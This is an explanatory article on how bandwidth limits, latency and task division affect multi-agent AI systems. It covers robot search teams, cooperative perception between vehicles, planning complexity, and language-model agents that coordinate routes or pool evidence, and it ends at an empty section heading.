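# Communication bandwidth and task division in multi-agent AI systems

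## What agents send one another, and what it costs

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work together on one task. Each program, called an *agent*, repeatedly observes, decides what to do and acts. Some agents control robots, cars or simulated players using a policy, a rule for choosing actions that is learned in training. In most recent systems, the agents run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. These agents can take actions such as searching the web, editing a file or writing to another agent.

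An agent's *observation* is what it perceives or reads, which the other agents may not have. A *channel* is any route by which one agent's information reaches another. A group can cover more of a problem than one agent can, but each member sees only part of it, and the channels between them limit how much of the rest each can learn.

Two robots might search an office building for a trapped person, with robot A starting in the east wing and robot B in the west. Each uses a laser scanner to build a map as it goes, and has a microphone that detects the direction of a sound but not its distance. Both detect knocking. A's bearing gives a line across the floor plan, and the person could be in any room along that line. B's bearing gives a different line, and the two cross in a single room. Together the robots have enough information to identify the room, but neither can do so until one sends its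 position and bearing to the other.

That message is a few numbers, and a map is far bigger. Much of the early research on robot teams ignored this difference. It assumed perfectly reliable communication among all the robots, according to the survey *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025).

### Three limits called bandwidth

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), an early research agenda for machines that have to cooperate, defines bandwidth as the amount of information a channel can transfer per unit of time. It points out that a narrow channel forces agents to compress what they send, and that the best compression depends on their goals. Researchers now also use the word, or the idea, for two other limits that arise with language models. We can call the three limits link capacity, token budget and uptake.

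*Link capacity* is the number of bits per second that a radio or cable can carry. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Reinforcement and Communication Learning for Distributed, Bandwidth-limited Multi-robot Exploration*, estimate that sharing a grid map takes about 2 megabits per second, while an underwater link rarely exceeds 100 kilobits per second. They trained simulated robots to explore indoor maps of 100 by 100 metres and to choose what to send in messages of at most 256 bytes. These robots sent up to 99.2 per cent less data than robots using a conventional planner that shares maps, and travelled only 2.4 per cent further.

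Without each other's maps, the robots also could not reliably determine which places a teammate had already covered, so the researchers let a run end once the team had explored between 90 and 100 per cent of the free space. That may be good enough for mapping a warehouse, but in a search for a trapped person, missing a room matters much more than taking a slightly longer route. When Ma and colleagues let the robots send maps as well as learned messages, the team travelled 9.2 per cent less far than with the conventional planner, so maps were still worth sending where the link could carry them. In *MEF-Explore* (2025), robots share their positions continuously over a slow link and their maps over a fast one when they come within range.

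Now suppose that language models control the two robots and write to each other. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A thousand tokens of English come to a few kilobytes, which almost any link can carry. The *token budget*, the number of tokens a system delivers to its agents, runs out much sooner than the link's capacity. The sender has to generate every token, and the receiver has to process it. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that this makes the overhead roughly twice that of writing the message alone, with transport adding a negligible amount.

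The receiver is also limited by its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) expresses this limit as a bound. If N agents each send a message of m tokens to one agent with a window of W tokens, N × m cannot exceed W. With a window of 100,000 tokens and messages of 1,000, one agent can read messages from at most 100 others, even if it leaves no room for its own instructions. Shorter messages allow more senders, but each message carries less information.

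The point at which messages become too short depends on the task. *TeamGym* (2026), a test environment for teams whose members hold different information, compared message limits and found the largest gains when the limit rose from 32 to 128 tokens. Letting each agent see more of the others' new messages had no consistent effect on success.

That second finding points to *uptake*, how much of a message the receiver can take in and use. Some theorists also use the word "bandwidth" for a version of uptake. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) defines "attention bandwidth" as the number of tokens a model can effectively attend to without losing information.

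Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, directly measured how well a model uses the information it receives. They gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, single steps from programming tasks and counted an answer as correct if it named both the right item to work on and the right type of action. The model was right 63.3 per cent of the time with only its local view, 29.4 per cent when given everything the sender knew in raw form, and 77.5 per cent when instead given a message of at most 128 tokens from a larger model. The raw context contained everything the short message could have drawn on, so missing information cannot explain the drop to 29.4 per cent.

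Short messages do not always help. When the sender was the same small model as the receiver, accuracy was 56.5 per cent, lower than the receiver achieved alone, so a good part of the gain came from the larger model's ability to select what mattered. On a test of tool use, where the small model already had most of what it needed, the larger model's messages lowered its score from 88.9 to 65.3 per cent. The raw context helped most of the OpenAI models in the same study, but the short message helped them more.

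Xie and colleagues write the value of a message as a difference:

U = R(0) − R(1) = A − τ

Here R(0) is the receiver's expected loss without the message, and R(1) is its expected loss with it. A is the improvement that the best possible reader of the same capacity would get from the message. The "protocol tax" τ is how much further the actual receiver falls short of that ideal reader with the message than without it, for instance because irrelevant text distracts it. A message that includes everything can have a large A and still increase the receiver's expected loss if τ is larger.

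A receiver can extract the right content from a message and still act wrongly. In a replay where several models got identical messages, MiniMax-M2.5 picked out the right item 61.3 per cent of the time but got both item and action right only 3.6 per cent. In many errors of this kind, the receiver chose to read a file where the answer key had "edit". A programmer might well read a file before editing it, so some of these errors may be differences of habit. A team that relies on the receiver to act at once would still have to account for them.

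Engineers drew a related distinction long before language models. Mostaani, Vu and colleagues recall in *Task-Oriented Communication Design at Scale* that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, founders of the mathematical study of communication, separated three problems: how accurately symbols arrive, how accurately they convey the intended meaning, and how well they serve the task. These correspond only loosely to link capacity, token budget and uptake, but both distinctions imply that some bits are more useful than others. The two robots gain more from the few bytes that hold B's bearing than from a megabit of corridor map.

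*Latency*, the delay between sending and receiving a message, is separate from bandwidth, so a channel can carry a lot of data and still be slow. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Messages take between three and 23 minutes to arrive, so engineers send general guidance and leave the driving to the rover. In the office building, a bearing that arrives a minute late is still useful because the trapped person has not moved, but a warning that A is about to enter a narrow corridor would arrive too late to help.

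### Dividing the work

*Task division* means splitting a task into subtasks and assigning them to agents. Whether low communication bandwidth hinders the agents depends mostly on how the subtasks rely on one another.

If robot A searches the ground floor and robot B the first floor, and neither floor affects the other, each can finish its part and report once. According to *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026), early robot teams often worked this way, exploring separate sections and then meeting at an agreed point to exchange maps. Ma and colleagues describe a later variant in which robots communicate only when one has finished its region and needs a new one. They object that these robots often cooperate poorly because none has up-to-date information about the others.

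The objection applies when the subtasks are *coupled*, meaning that the right choice in one depends on what an agent chooses or finds in another. Suppose A discovers that the main staircase has collapsed, and B's route runs up that staircase. A report at the end of the search, which is enough for independent subtasks, would reach B too late. Coupled subtasks need messages during the work, and if the channel cannot carry them, the team must either accept the resulting mistakes or divide the task differently. Splitting the building by floors reduces how much the robots need to communicate, though it may leave one idle while the other still has ten rooms to search.

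Xie and colleagues offer a small model of why coupling makes a missed message expensive. Let D be the gap between what the agents' shared plan or files contain and what they ought to contain. From one step to the next,

D(next) = k + λ × max(D − q, 0)

where k is new error, q is the error that the agents repair in this step, and λ is the share of the remainder that carries over. Now compare two runs that differ only in one early mistake. As long as repairs have not wiped out the gap in either run, each step multiplies the difference between them by λ. If λ is 0.5, about 6 per cent of the mistake is left after four steps. If λ is 1, as when two agents build on the same faulty file, all of it is still there. The model reduces a messy situation to one number, so it is an aid to thought and no forecast. But it does explain why the same lost message can be trivial in one project and ruinous in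 another.

### The formal picture

Planning theory has a standard description of a team like the two robots, the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. As Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set it out, it consists of:

- the possible states of the world, such as where the robots and the person are and which doors are shut;
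- a set of actions for each agent, and the probability of each next state given what all the agents do;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- one reward, which the whole team shares.

A *local policy* assigns an action to every sequence of observations an agent might have made so far. Each agent acts only on its own observations, but the planner, who knows the whole model, chooses all the local policies in advance. The problem is to decide whether some combination of local policies yields an expected total reward of at least K within a fixed number of steps T, called the "finite horizon".

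For two or more agents this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and "complete" means as hard as anything in that class. It follows that no method can solve every case in polynomial time, and exact methods will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a single agent with incomplete information the problem is PSPACE-complete: a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially, though probably not quickly. (The dates of the online copies mislead here. Bernstein and colleagues first presented their result in 2000 and published the journal version in 2002, the year in which the paper by Pynadath and Tambe discussed below also appeared.)

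Suppose each robot in a team observes one of two things at every step and then chooses between two actions. Over ten steps, a robot could face any of 2,046 different observation histories, so it alone has 2 to the power of 2,046 possible local policies. A robot working alone can avoid searching through all of them by working out the best action for one history at a time. This method fails in a team because robot A's best action depends on what robot B will do, and B's action depends on observations that A has not received.

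The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares at random on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent then lays a tile on its own square without knowing the other's. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must match, and if they are the same square, the tiles must be identical. The agents can be certain of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire grid, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is a known NEXP-complete problem. If one agent could send the other the position of its square, they would not need to agree on a tiling in advance.

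Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model. They proved that if messages are free and an agent can send its complete observation, then sending everything is at least as good as any other policy, because an agent with more information can still act as it would have with less. The team then amounts to a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action, and the complexity of planning drops to PSPACE-complete. If the combined observations always reveal the exact state of the world, planning takes only polynomial time.

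This may help real systems less than it seems. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that agents remember all of them. They also assume that receiving more information never hurts an agent, but the raw context more than halved Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy. Once messages can have a cost, the general problem is NEXP-complete again. This is a worst-case result, and its proof uses teams that cannot send messages at all, so it doesn't show how hard planning is when messages have a low cost. Easier planning also need not lead to better results. Pynadath and Tambe observe that cutting off all the agents' sensors would make planning easier too, but the team would do worse.

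Practical systems therefore use rules of thumb about when a message is worth sending. One that Pynadath and Tambe examine, from a teamwork program called STEAM, has an agent announce that the team has reached its goal if

τ × C(mt) > C(c)

In this rule, τ is the probability that the others have not noticed (unrelated to the protocol tax above), C(mt) is the cost if they carry on regardless, and C(c) is the cost of the message. Suppose A has found the trapped person and there is an 80 per cent chance that B does not know. If B does not know, it will waste ten minutes on further searching, so the expected waste is eight minutes. If A has to drive back to get a radio signal, it should do so if the drive takes three minutes but not if it takes twelve. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a wide range of situations, so the rule is a sensible approximation but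 not optimal.

### Four kinds of channel

Vehicles and robots send *sensor data*, either raw or processed, such as laser scans or maps. Language-model agents mostly send *text*, which people can also read. Agents that write software or long documents together often leave their work in *shared files*, which the other agents have to open to see it. In some experimental systems, one model passes its *internal states*, the long lists of numbers it computes before producing a word, directly to another. The advantage, according to *Beyond tokens*, is that a single text token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state also includes the alternatives to that token and how likely the model rated each one.

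## Vehicles and robots that share what they sense

When a car is about to turn across a junction, a lorry may block its sensors' view of an oncoming car. Better sensors on the turning car would not help, but a vehicle on the other side of the junction, or a scanner on a traffic light, may have a clear view. In *cooperative perception*, vehicles and roadside units share what they sense by radio, so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors.

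All the agents here have the same task, detecting every object nearby, so nobody has to split it up in advance. But they can still divide up what they send. If several vehicles can see the same patch of road, only one should send its view of it, so the others can save their bandwidth.

### Points, features and boxes

Many of these systems use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions and produces a cloud of points. A neural network on each vehicle turns the points into a *feature map*, a grid of the scene from above in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing what is there. The network uses this map to compute detections, which are boxes that each have a position, size, direction and confidence level. A vehicle can send the points, the features or the boxes.

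Raw points preserve everything the scanner measured, including evidence too weak for one vehicle to use. Suppose vehicle B's scanner gets four reflections from the rear of a half-hidden car, and vehicle C's gets four from its bonnet. Neither detector reports a car, but a detector with all eight points might. If B and C share only boxes, they have nothing to send. Features can preserve some of this evidence, and a sender can leave out the cells that don't matter, but features are useful only to a receiver whose network has learned to interpret them.

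The three options differ enormously in size. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Where2comm*, give figures for V2X-Sim, a simulated driving dataset, from which we can work out the size of one frame:

- *Points.* The researchers sort the points into a grid of 256 × 256 × 13 cells. With one bit per cell for "something here" or "nothing here", that is 851,968 bits.
- *Features.* The full feature map takes 2²⁰ bytes, or 8,388,608 bits. It consists of 262,144 numbers of 32 bits each.
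- *Boxes.* The list of detections takes about 455 bytes, or 3,640 bits. A box consists of seven 32-bit numbers, so this is room for about 16 boxes.

The feature map is usually smaller than the points, but here it is ten times larger because the grid has already discarded each point's exact position and the researchers did not compress the features. An original scan of, for example, 100,000 points with four 32-bit numbers each would take 12.8 million bits.

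In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) fitted three cars and a roadside unit with lidar and commercial radios for C-V2X, a standard for direct communication between vehicles. According to Wang, Waqar and colleagues (2025), in *Assemble the Puzzle*, this benchmark assumes a rate of 1.6 megabits per second, and the radios reach only about 0.7 when all four participants broadcast. The lidars produce ten frames per second, so even the higher rate leaves 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, for each frame.

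| What a vehicle sends | Size of one V2X-Sim frame | Time at 1.6 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Points, sorted into a grid | 106 kilobytes | 0.53 seconds |
| Full feature map | 1,049 kilobytes | 5.2 seconds |
| Boxes | 0.46 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds |

Only the boxes arrive before the scanner produces the next frame. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) reports a similar size for object-level data in a different system, about 3 kilobytes per second at five frames per second. One competing system needed up to 200,000 kilobytes per second for its dense features.

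Sharing boxes takes little bandwidth, but it may not help much. Researchers usually score detectors by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The scores in this section count a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of the space they cover together. On V2X-Sim, Hu and colleagues report a score of 45.8 for a vehicle on its own, 46.7 with shared boxes and 58.0 with the full feature maps of an earlier system, DiscoNet. On a camera dataset called OPV2V, sharing boxes lowered the score from 22.7 to 8.2. On a newer version of V2X-Sim, it raised the score from 65.9 to 72.3.

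### Choosing what to send

Most of a feature map describes empty road, and much of the rest describes things the receiver can already see. *Where2comm* was an early system that used this to shorten messages. It works as follows:

1. Each vehicle computes its feature map and, from it, a *confidence map*. This gives every cell a number between 0 and 1 for how confident the detector is that the cell contains an object.
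2. Each vehicle subtracts its confidence map from 1 to get a *request map*. A high value means that the vehicle has detected nothing in that cell, either because the cell is empty or because something blocks the view.
3. In the first round, the vehicles know nothing of one another's needs. Each broadcasts its request map and the features of the cells where it is most confident, using about 20 per cent of the bandwidth.
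4. In the second round, a sender multiplies its own confidence by the receiver's request, cell by cell. It sends the features of the cells with the highest products, as many as the remaining bandwidth allows. If it selects no cell, it sends that receiver nothing.
5. The receiver merges these features with its own, giving more weight to cells where the sender was confident, and computes its boxes from the result.

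For the car behind the lorry, the sender's confidence is 0.9 and the receiver's is 0.1, so the request is 0.9 and the product is 0.81. For a car that both can see, with a confidence of 0.9 on each side, the product is 0.09. For empty road where both have a confidence of 0.05, it is about 0.05. The sender therefore picks the hidden car first.

The system scored 59.1 on V2X-Sim when it sent the full map. It scored 58.9 with messages of about 16 kilobytes, 1.5 per cent of the full map, and 54.2 with messages of 2.2 kilobytes. In theory, then, a vehicle can get nearly all the benefit of sharing features within the radio link's limit of 20 kilobytes per frame.

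The reported sizes somewhat understate the communication, because Hu and colleagues count only the feature numbers and leave out the request map and the positions of the chosen cells. Their best-known claim is that *Where2comm* beat an earlier system on OPV2V with 100,000 times less communication, which works out to 51 bytes against 5 megabytes. But 51 bytes holds only 13 numbers, so the parts they left out could easily be larger than the data they counted.

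Because the selection rule relies on each agent's own confidence, it also tends to favour what one agent already knows over what two could work out together. If both vehicles have a confidence of 0.3 about a half-hidden car, the product is 0.21, and the cell may be passed over for others. Yet combining views could help most in this case, as with the two robots' bearings in the office building.

Wang and colleagues address a related weakness in *Where2comm*. Each sender compares its own map with one receiver's request, so if three vehicles see the hidden car, all three send data about it. In JigsawComm, each vehicle first broadcasts a short list of its most valuable cells, with a score for each, along with its boxes, which add only about 0.2 kilobytes. Every vehicle then has the same lists and can work out the same ranking without further negotiation. The vehicle with the highest score for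 a cell sends its features. If there is room, the runner-up does too, because a view from another side may add something, while a third mostly repeats the first two. A vehicle that misses another vehicle's list may send a duplicate, but it never skips a cell that it should cover.

The scores have to reflect what each vehicle's view adds to the others. To train the part of the network that predicts them, the researchers ran the detector with all the vehicles' features, removed one vehicle's contribution and measured how much the result changed. A view that gives a confident detection of a car still gets a low score if a neighbouring vehicle sees that car better.

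JigsawComm beat every system the researchers compared it with on V2X-Real, a dataset from real roads, while sending 0.45 kilobytes per vehicle per frame. Some of the others sent 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Unlike Hu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues counted every byte, including the lists and the boxes.

### What a real radio link does to the results

Many published comparisons assume that messages arrive immediately and intact. Wu and colleagues tested seven systems, six of them on detection, using both the link they had measured and an unlimited one. The table shows four of these systems, each with one car receiving data from two other cars and the roadside unit.

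| System | Data per frame | Delivery time | Score, unlimited link | Score, C-V2X link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 megabytes | 107 seconds | 75 | 23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 megabytes | 10 seconds | 74 | 52 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 megabytes | 5.2 seconds | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 megabytes | 0.9 seconds | 73 | 61 |

ERMVP scores highest of these on an unlimited link and CoSDH lowest, but CoSDH scores highest on the real link, so a developer who chose by the usual benchmark would have picked the wrong system. Extra helpers lowered V2VNet's score from 33 with only the roadside unit to 23 with all three, because more senders meant longer delays. The cars scored between 22 and 24 on their own with one standard detector, so V2VNet with all three helpers gained nothing from 30 megabytes of shared data.

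The cause is delay. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 12 metres in the 0.9 seconds that CoSDH takes and almost 140 metres in the 10 seconds that V2X-ViT takes. The receiver then combines its current view with an older one in which every moving car is in the wrong place. Even CoSDH's delay is too long for an emergency stop.

JigsawComm did better on the same recorded link. Wang and colleagues report that it scored 74.5, compared with 79.8 without the link's limits, and beat every earlier system they tested on the link by at least 15.5 points. These are the developers' own results on a dataset with 24 scenes and labels only for cars, so they provide little evidence about cyclists or pedestrians. Still, they suggest that the bandwidth problem is largely solvable for this task.

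Lost packets are harder to avoid. To test their effect separately from that of limited bandwidth, Wu and colleagues had each car send only a thinned-out set of points from inside the correct bounding boxes. A real car could not do this, because it would need to know already where the objects were, but it made the data small enough for the link. The radio still lost about 38 per cent of packets and took about 31 milliseconds to deliver data, and detection remained worse than on a perfect link.

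Shorter messages may make packet losses more damaging. *Sparse2comm* (2026) points out that feature selection and packet loss both remove content from the same stream. If three vehicles all send data about the hidden car, the receiver can lose two of the messages and still detect it, but if the system has arranged for only one vehicle to send that data, a single lost packet can make the receiver miss the car. JigsawComm's second view gives some protection, but only when there is spare bandwidth.

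*Position error* affects even a message that arrives instantly and complete. A sender describes objects relative to itself, so the receiver has to know where the sender is. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* (2026), a simulation of highway traffic, models the error of satellite positioning as random with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A typical car is about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, so its reported box no longer overlaps the real car if it shifts 2 metres sideways. After a 2-metre shift forwards, the overlap is 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that counts as a correct detection.

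Hu and colleagues tested only position errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.6 metres. *Where2comm* outperformed a single agent throughout this range, but on their drone dataset V2VNet did worse than a single agent at errors above 0.4 metres, and DiscoNet did worse above 0.5. The cars in *CooperScene* had high-precision receivers, and the researchers later aligned the scans to within about 0.2 metres for most frames. Its scores therefore don't measure how well these systems would work with ordinary satellite positioning.

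### When a smaller message also shrinks the policy

*Where2comm* shortens a message by leaving out cells of the sender's feature map, while the sender keeps the whole map for itself. In many teams that learn to communicate by trial and error, a network turns an agent's observation into a list of numbers, which the agent both sends as its message and uses to choose its own action. If the designers cut the message from 64 numbers to four, the agent must also choose its action from a four-number summary of what it saw, even though its own observation never has to cross the link.

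Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, call this a double penalty because the team learns less from each message and each agent has less capacity for making decisions. A designer who sees performance collapse may blame the narrow channel when the real cause is a policy that has become too small.

Their system, SLIM, has separate paths for acting on an observation and communicating it. One network encodes the observation, and the policy receives this encoding in full. A second, smaller network compresses the encoding into a message of *d* numbers. The receiving agent combines incoming messages into a summary and chooses its action from that summary and its own full encoding. In tasks where old information stays useful, the agent also keeps all past messages, so the summary can include what a teammate saw 20 steps ago.

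To compare systems that spend their bandwidth in different ways, the researchers define a budget β:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the fraction of the team that an agent sends messages to, k is the number of message rounds per step, and d is the number of values in each message. With a budget of 8, an agent can send eight values to everyone in one round, or eight values to half the team in each of two rounds.

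SLIM was tested in small simulated worlds at budgets from 64 down to 1. In one world, predators with a narrow field of view search a grid for stationary prey. In another, cars that cannot see each other must cross a junction without colliding. At a budget of 64, SLIM matched or beat the alternatives. In the harder predator task, it took 12.6 steps on average, against 14.1 for the next best system. When its budget was cut to 8, it took 13.1 steps. Most of the other systems got much worse as the budget shrank, while SLIM got slightly worse in the junction task.

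This fits the double-penalty explanation but does not prove it. TarMAC, an older system in the comparison, also keeps messages separate from the policy, yet it too deteriorated in most of the tasks. Canesse and colleagues attribute a weakness of TarMAC to its messages arriving one step late. SLIM therefore differs from competing systems in more than one way, and the researchers tested the effect of removing only one part, the store of past messages. Comparing SLIM with a version that used a shared path would have tested the explanation more directly.

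The budget also counts numbers, and a single 32-bit number can take more than four billion values, enough to identify a cell on a small grid. Success with one number per message is therefore less surprising than it sounds, at least where an agent mostly needs to know a teammate's position. Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that β leaves out rounding, packet headers, delay and loss, all of which would matter on a link like the one in *CooperScene*.

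### Nine robots and three planners

The vehicles described so far share what they see, and each then drives itself. Agents that must plan movements that can get in each other's way also need to know something about each other's plans. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) used language models as planners to study how much agents need to know.

Nine robots have to reach their goals within 48 time steps on a 16 × 16 grid with walls. Two robots collide if they enter the same cell at the same time or swap cells. Three agents, all running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each write the routes for three robots. A plan's score is the sum of the robots' arrival times, plus 100 for each collision, and lower is better. A robot that never arrives adds 148 plus its remaining distance. The best possible plans score 144 on one map and 147 on another.

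The agents never write to each other. All information passes through a coordinating program, which works in rounds:

1. Each agent gets the current plan for its own robots and makes up to three attempts to improve it, while the rest of the plan stays frozen.
2. The program checks each agent's best attempt against the complete plan.
3. If it finds a collision between robots of different agents, it reports this. From then on, the agents concerned see the other robot's current route, and the program counts collisions with it when it scores their attempts.
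4. In the simpler version, the program accepts the single proposal that lowers the total cost most. In the other version, it tests every combination of the three proposals and accepts the best.

In one run, robot 1 was due to swap cells with another agent's robot 8 at step 11. Robot 1's agent could see robot 8's route and moved robot 1 to a different path of the same length, which lowered the cost of the whole plan from 244 to the optimum of 144. The two paths were equally good for robot 1 alone, so the agent would have had no reason to switch if it hadn't known robot 8's route.

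Ilin and Richtárik compared the team with a single agent that saw and planned for all nine robots. They also compared it with three such agents that worked in parallel on the same plan, with the program taking the best answer from each round. Each row below covers 20 runs per map, except the last, which covers 10. The gap is how far the final plan's cost was above the optimum.

| Planner | Runs without collisions or undelivered robots (map 1 / map 2) | Mean gap | Mean search time in seconds |
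|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% / 95% | 12.0 / 19.5 | 613 / 538 |
| Three single agents in parallel | 95% / 90% | 18.9 / 21.6 | 326 / 326 |
| Team, one proposal accepted per round | 100% / 100% | 5.9 / 7.2 | 481 / 482 |
| Team, best combination accepted | 100% / 100% | 5.4 / 12.8 | 340 / 310 |
| Team without information about other agents' robots | 0% / 20% | 313.1 / 181.4 | 326 / 178 |

Three single agents in parallel were faster than the simpler team but found worse plans. With the better rule for combining proposals, the team was about as fast as the parallel agents and still found better plans on average. On the second map, the difference in means is not statistically clear, and much of it comes from a few bad runs by the single agents, though the medians favour the simpler team. The team also costs more. On the first map, the simpler version made 47 model calls per run and cost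 23 cents, compared with 28 calls and 16 cents for the single agent.

The single agent had all the information, so missing information cannot explain its worse plans. Link capacity would not be a reason to withhold routes either. A route is 48 choices among five moves, or about 14 bytes, so the routes of the six robots that belong to other agents take up less than 100 bytes. The single agent may have planned worse because it had more to read and keep track of than a planner with three robots and a few relevant neighbours. But it also changed only one route per answer, while a team agent could revise three, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reading less from the benefit of changing more routes at once.

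On a larger task, the researchers treated the two maps as two floors of a building, with 18 robots. The simpler team of six agents took a median of 595 seconds, compared with 1,200 for the single agent, and again found better plans. Robots on different floors never met, and the researchers had assigned each agent to one floor, so the team started with a division that left nothing to coordinate between floors. The researchers could therefore assemble the team's results from the earlier runs on each map. The single agent had to read about both floors in every prompt.

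In the test without information about peers, the agents' tasks were still coupled, but the agents received neither collision reports nor other agents' routes. The program still checked every proposal. Only two of 20 runs ended with a safe plan. On the first map, every run delivered all nine robots but left between one and five collisions, all between robots of different agents. Excluding collision penalties, the plans averaged only 3.1 above the optimum, so each agent had solved its own part well.

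The program let these collisions through because a proposal that causes one can still improve the plan early in a run, when delivering a robot saves more than the 100-point collision penalty. An agent has to repair the collision later. In six of the ten runs on the first map, each agent's own robots were soon taking shortest routes without hitting one another, so no agent could find anything left to improve, and the plan stopped changing with its collisions unresolved. The check could reject a bad proposal but gave the agent no guidance on which alternative to try.

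This test removed the collision reports and the routes together, so we do not know whether a bare warning ("robot 1 collides at step 11") would have been enough. Ilin and Richtárik also did not vary the amount of detail to find the smallest useful message.

The need for information fell during a run. In the first round with the combining rule, 34 of 58 pairs of proposals on the first map conflicted, meaning that the two together gained less than the sum of their separate gains. Once a plan was safe, usually at most one agent still found an improvement, so there was little left to coordinate. A team with a limited message budget might therefore do well to use most of it early.

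Even when agents could see the relevant routes, six of the simpler team's final plans stopped short of the optimum, though all were within three points of it. These plans could improve only if two agents changed their routes at the same time. Each agent searched while the other's route stayed fixed, so neither could find the improvement alone, and the protocol didn't allow them to propose a joint change.

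## Language-model agents that each hold part of the evidence

In the experiment with nine robots, a program decided which routes each agent saw. Language-model agents that write to one another usually decide for themselves what to pass on, and they can choose badly even when the channel has plenty of bandwidth.

Suppose a customer orders a cable with one of two connector types. Agent A can see the order, agent B can see what the warehouse delivered, and a third agent has to say whether they match. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. If A and B each send the connector type they see, which takes one bit, the third agent can determine whether they match. If they instead send honest estimates of the chance of a match, both estimates are always 50 per cent, so the third agent learns nothing about whether they match.

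*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses this example to introduce three requirements. The message must contain enough information for the decision (*sufficiency*), the sender must pick out the relevant part of what it knows (*selection*), and the receiver must use the message correctly (*utilisation*). The two estimates fail the first requirement, so even a receiver that used them perfectly could not make the decision from them.

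To tell these failures apart, Chu and Shen built tasks whose correct probabilities they could calculate exactly. The agents in each test were copies of one small open-weight model, either Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B. They also used Gemma-4-E4B, a model from another family, as a check on some tasks. When agents sent facts, a relay program copied the values into the message, so agents could omit facts but not misquote them. A final copy of the model, the reader, answered from the messages. In the main comparisons, the agents could deliver 64 tokens per case.

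### What an estimate leaves out

Chu and Shen score answers by *log loss*. If the reader gave probability p to what turned out to be true, the loss is −ln p, measured in units called nats. A reader that was certain and right loses nothing, and one that said 50 per cent loses ln 2, about 0.693. The lowest average loss anyone can achieve is the *conditional entropy* H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains once the reader knows Z. The *reporting loss* compares this minimum for two kinds of message:

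Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

Here S is what all the agents know, U is all their private evidence, and P is the list of probabilities that each agent would correctly report from its own evidence. The last term is the *conditional mutual information*, which is how much a reader who already had the estimates would still learn from the evidence. For the cable, the uncertainty is ln 2 given the estimates and zero given the connector types, so Δ = ln 2 − 0, or one bit, which is all the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds. Because the definition assumes correct estimates, better models could not reduce this loss.

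In other cases the estimates lose no information. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or healthy. All three agents see an inspection result that is right 75 per cent of the time, and each has its own sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. The inspection and two sensors indicate a fault, and the third sensor indicates no fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for a fault. A sensor that indicates a fault multiplies the odds by 7/3, and one that indicates no fault multiplies them by 3/7. The agents' odds are therefore 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7, or estimates of 87.5, 87.5 and about 56 per cent.

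Multiplying the three odds gives 63, or 98.4 per cent, but this counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds of 3 gives the correct odds of 7, or 87.5 per cent. A plain average of the estimates would give 77 per cent. In general, the method multiplies the odds of n agents and divides by the shared odds to the power n − 1. It works whenever the agents' private evidence is independent once the true outcome is fixed, as with sensors whose errors are unrelated. With this correction, estimates from both Qwen models gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings that Chu and Shen tested.

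The same method failed on a fuller version of the cable task, in which the product must have the right connector and also meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. All three models got 44 of 60 cases right (73 per cent) from estimates, compared with 60 of 60 when a program forwarded the facts to the reader. Always answering "no" would be right about as often, 72 per cent of the time, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible. The estimates reflected capacity and temperature but never the connector. For example, an agent whose order needs only the lower capacity and temperature reports 50 per cent, and one whose order needs the higher of both reports 12.5 per cent, whichever connector the order needs.

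Chu and Shen also checked whether Δ predicts how much a real model loses. They gave each of two agents a sensor reading and one bit of a code. Whether the two bits matched was a further clue to the machine's state, but one bit alone gave no information about it. By varying the noise, they set Δ to nine values from zero to 0.693 nats. For Qwen3.5-27B, the measured gap between the pooled estimates and those of a reader with all the facts stayed within 0.020 nats of Δ.

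The smaller Qwen model's results fit the theory less well. When it had all the facts, 19 of its 288 answers were invalid, mostly because they contradicted the probability the model gave. Estimates beat facts in six of the nine settings with the heavy penalty for invalid answers, but in none when those answers were excluded. A reader that receives facts has to combine them itself, whereas a short program can combine estimates without mistakes. A team with an unreliable reader may therefore sometimes do better with estimates, even though they contain less information.

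### Asking before answering

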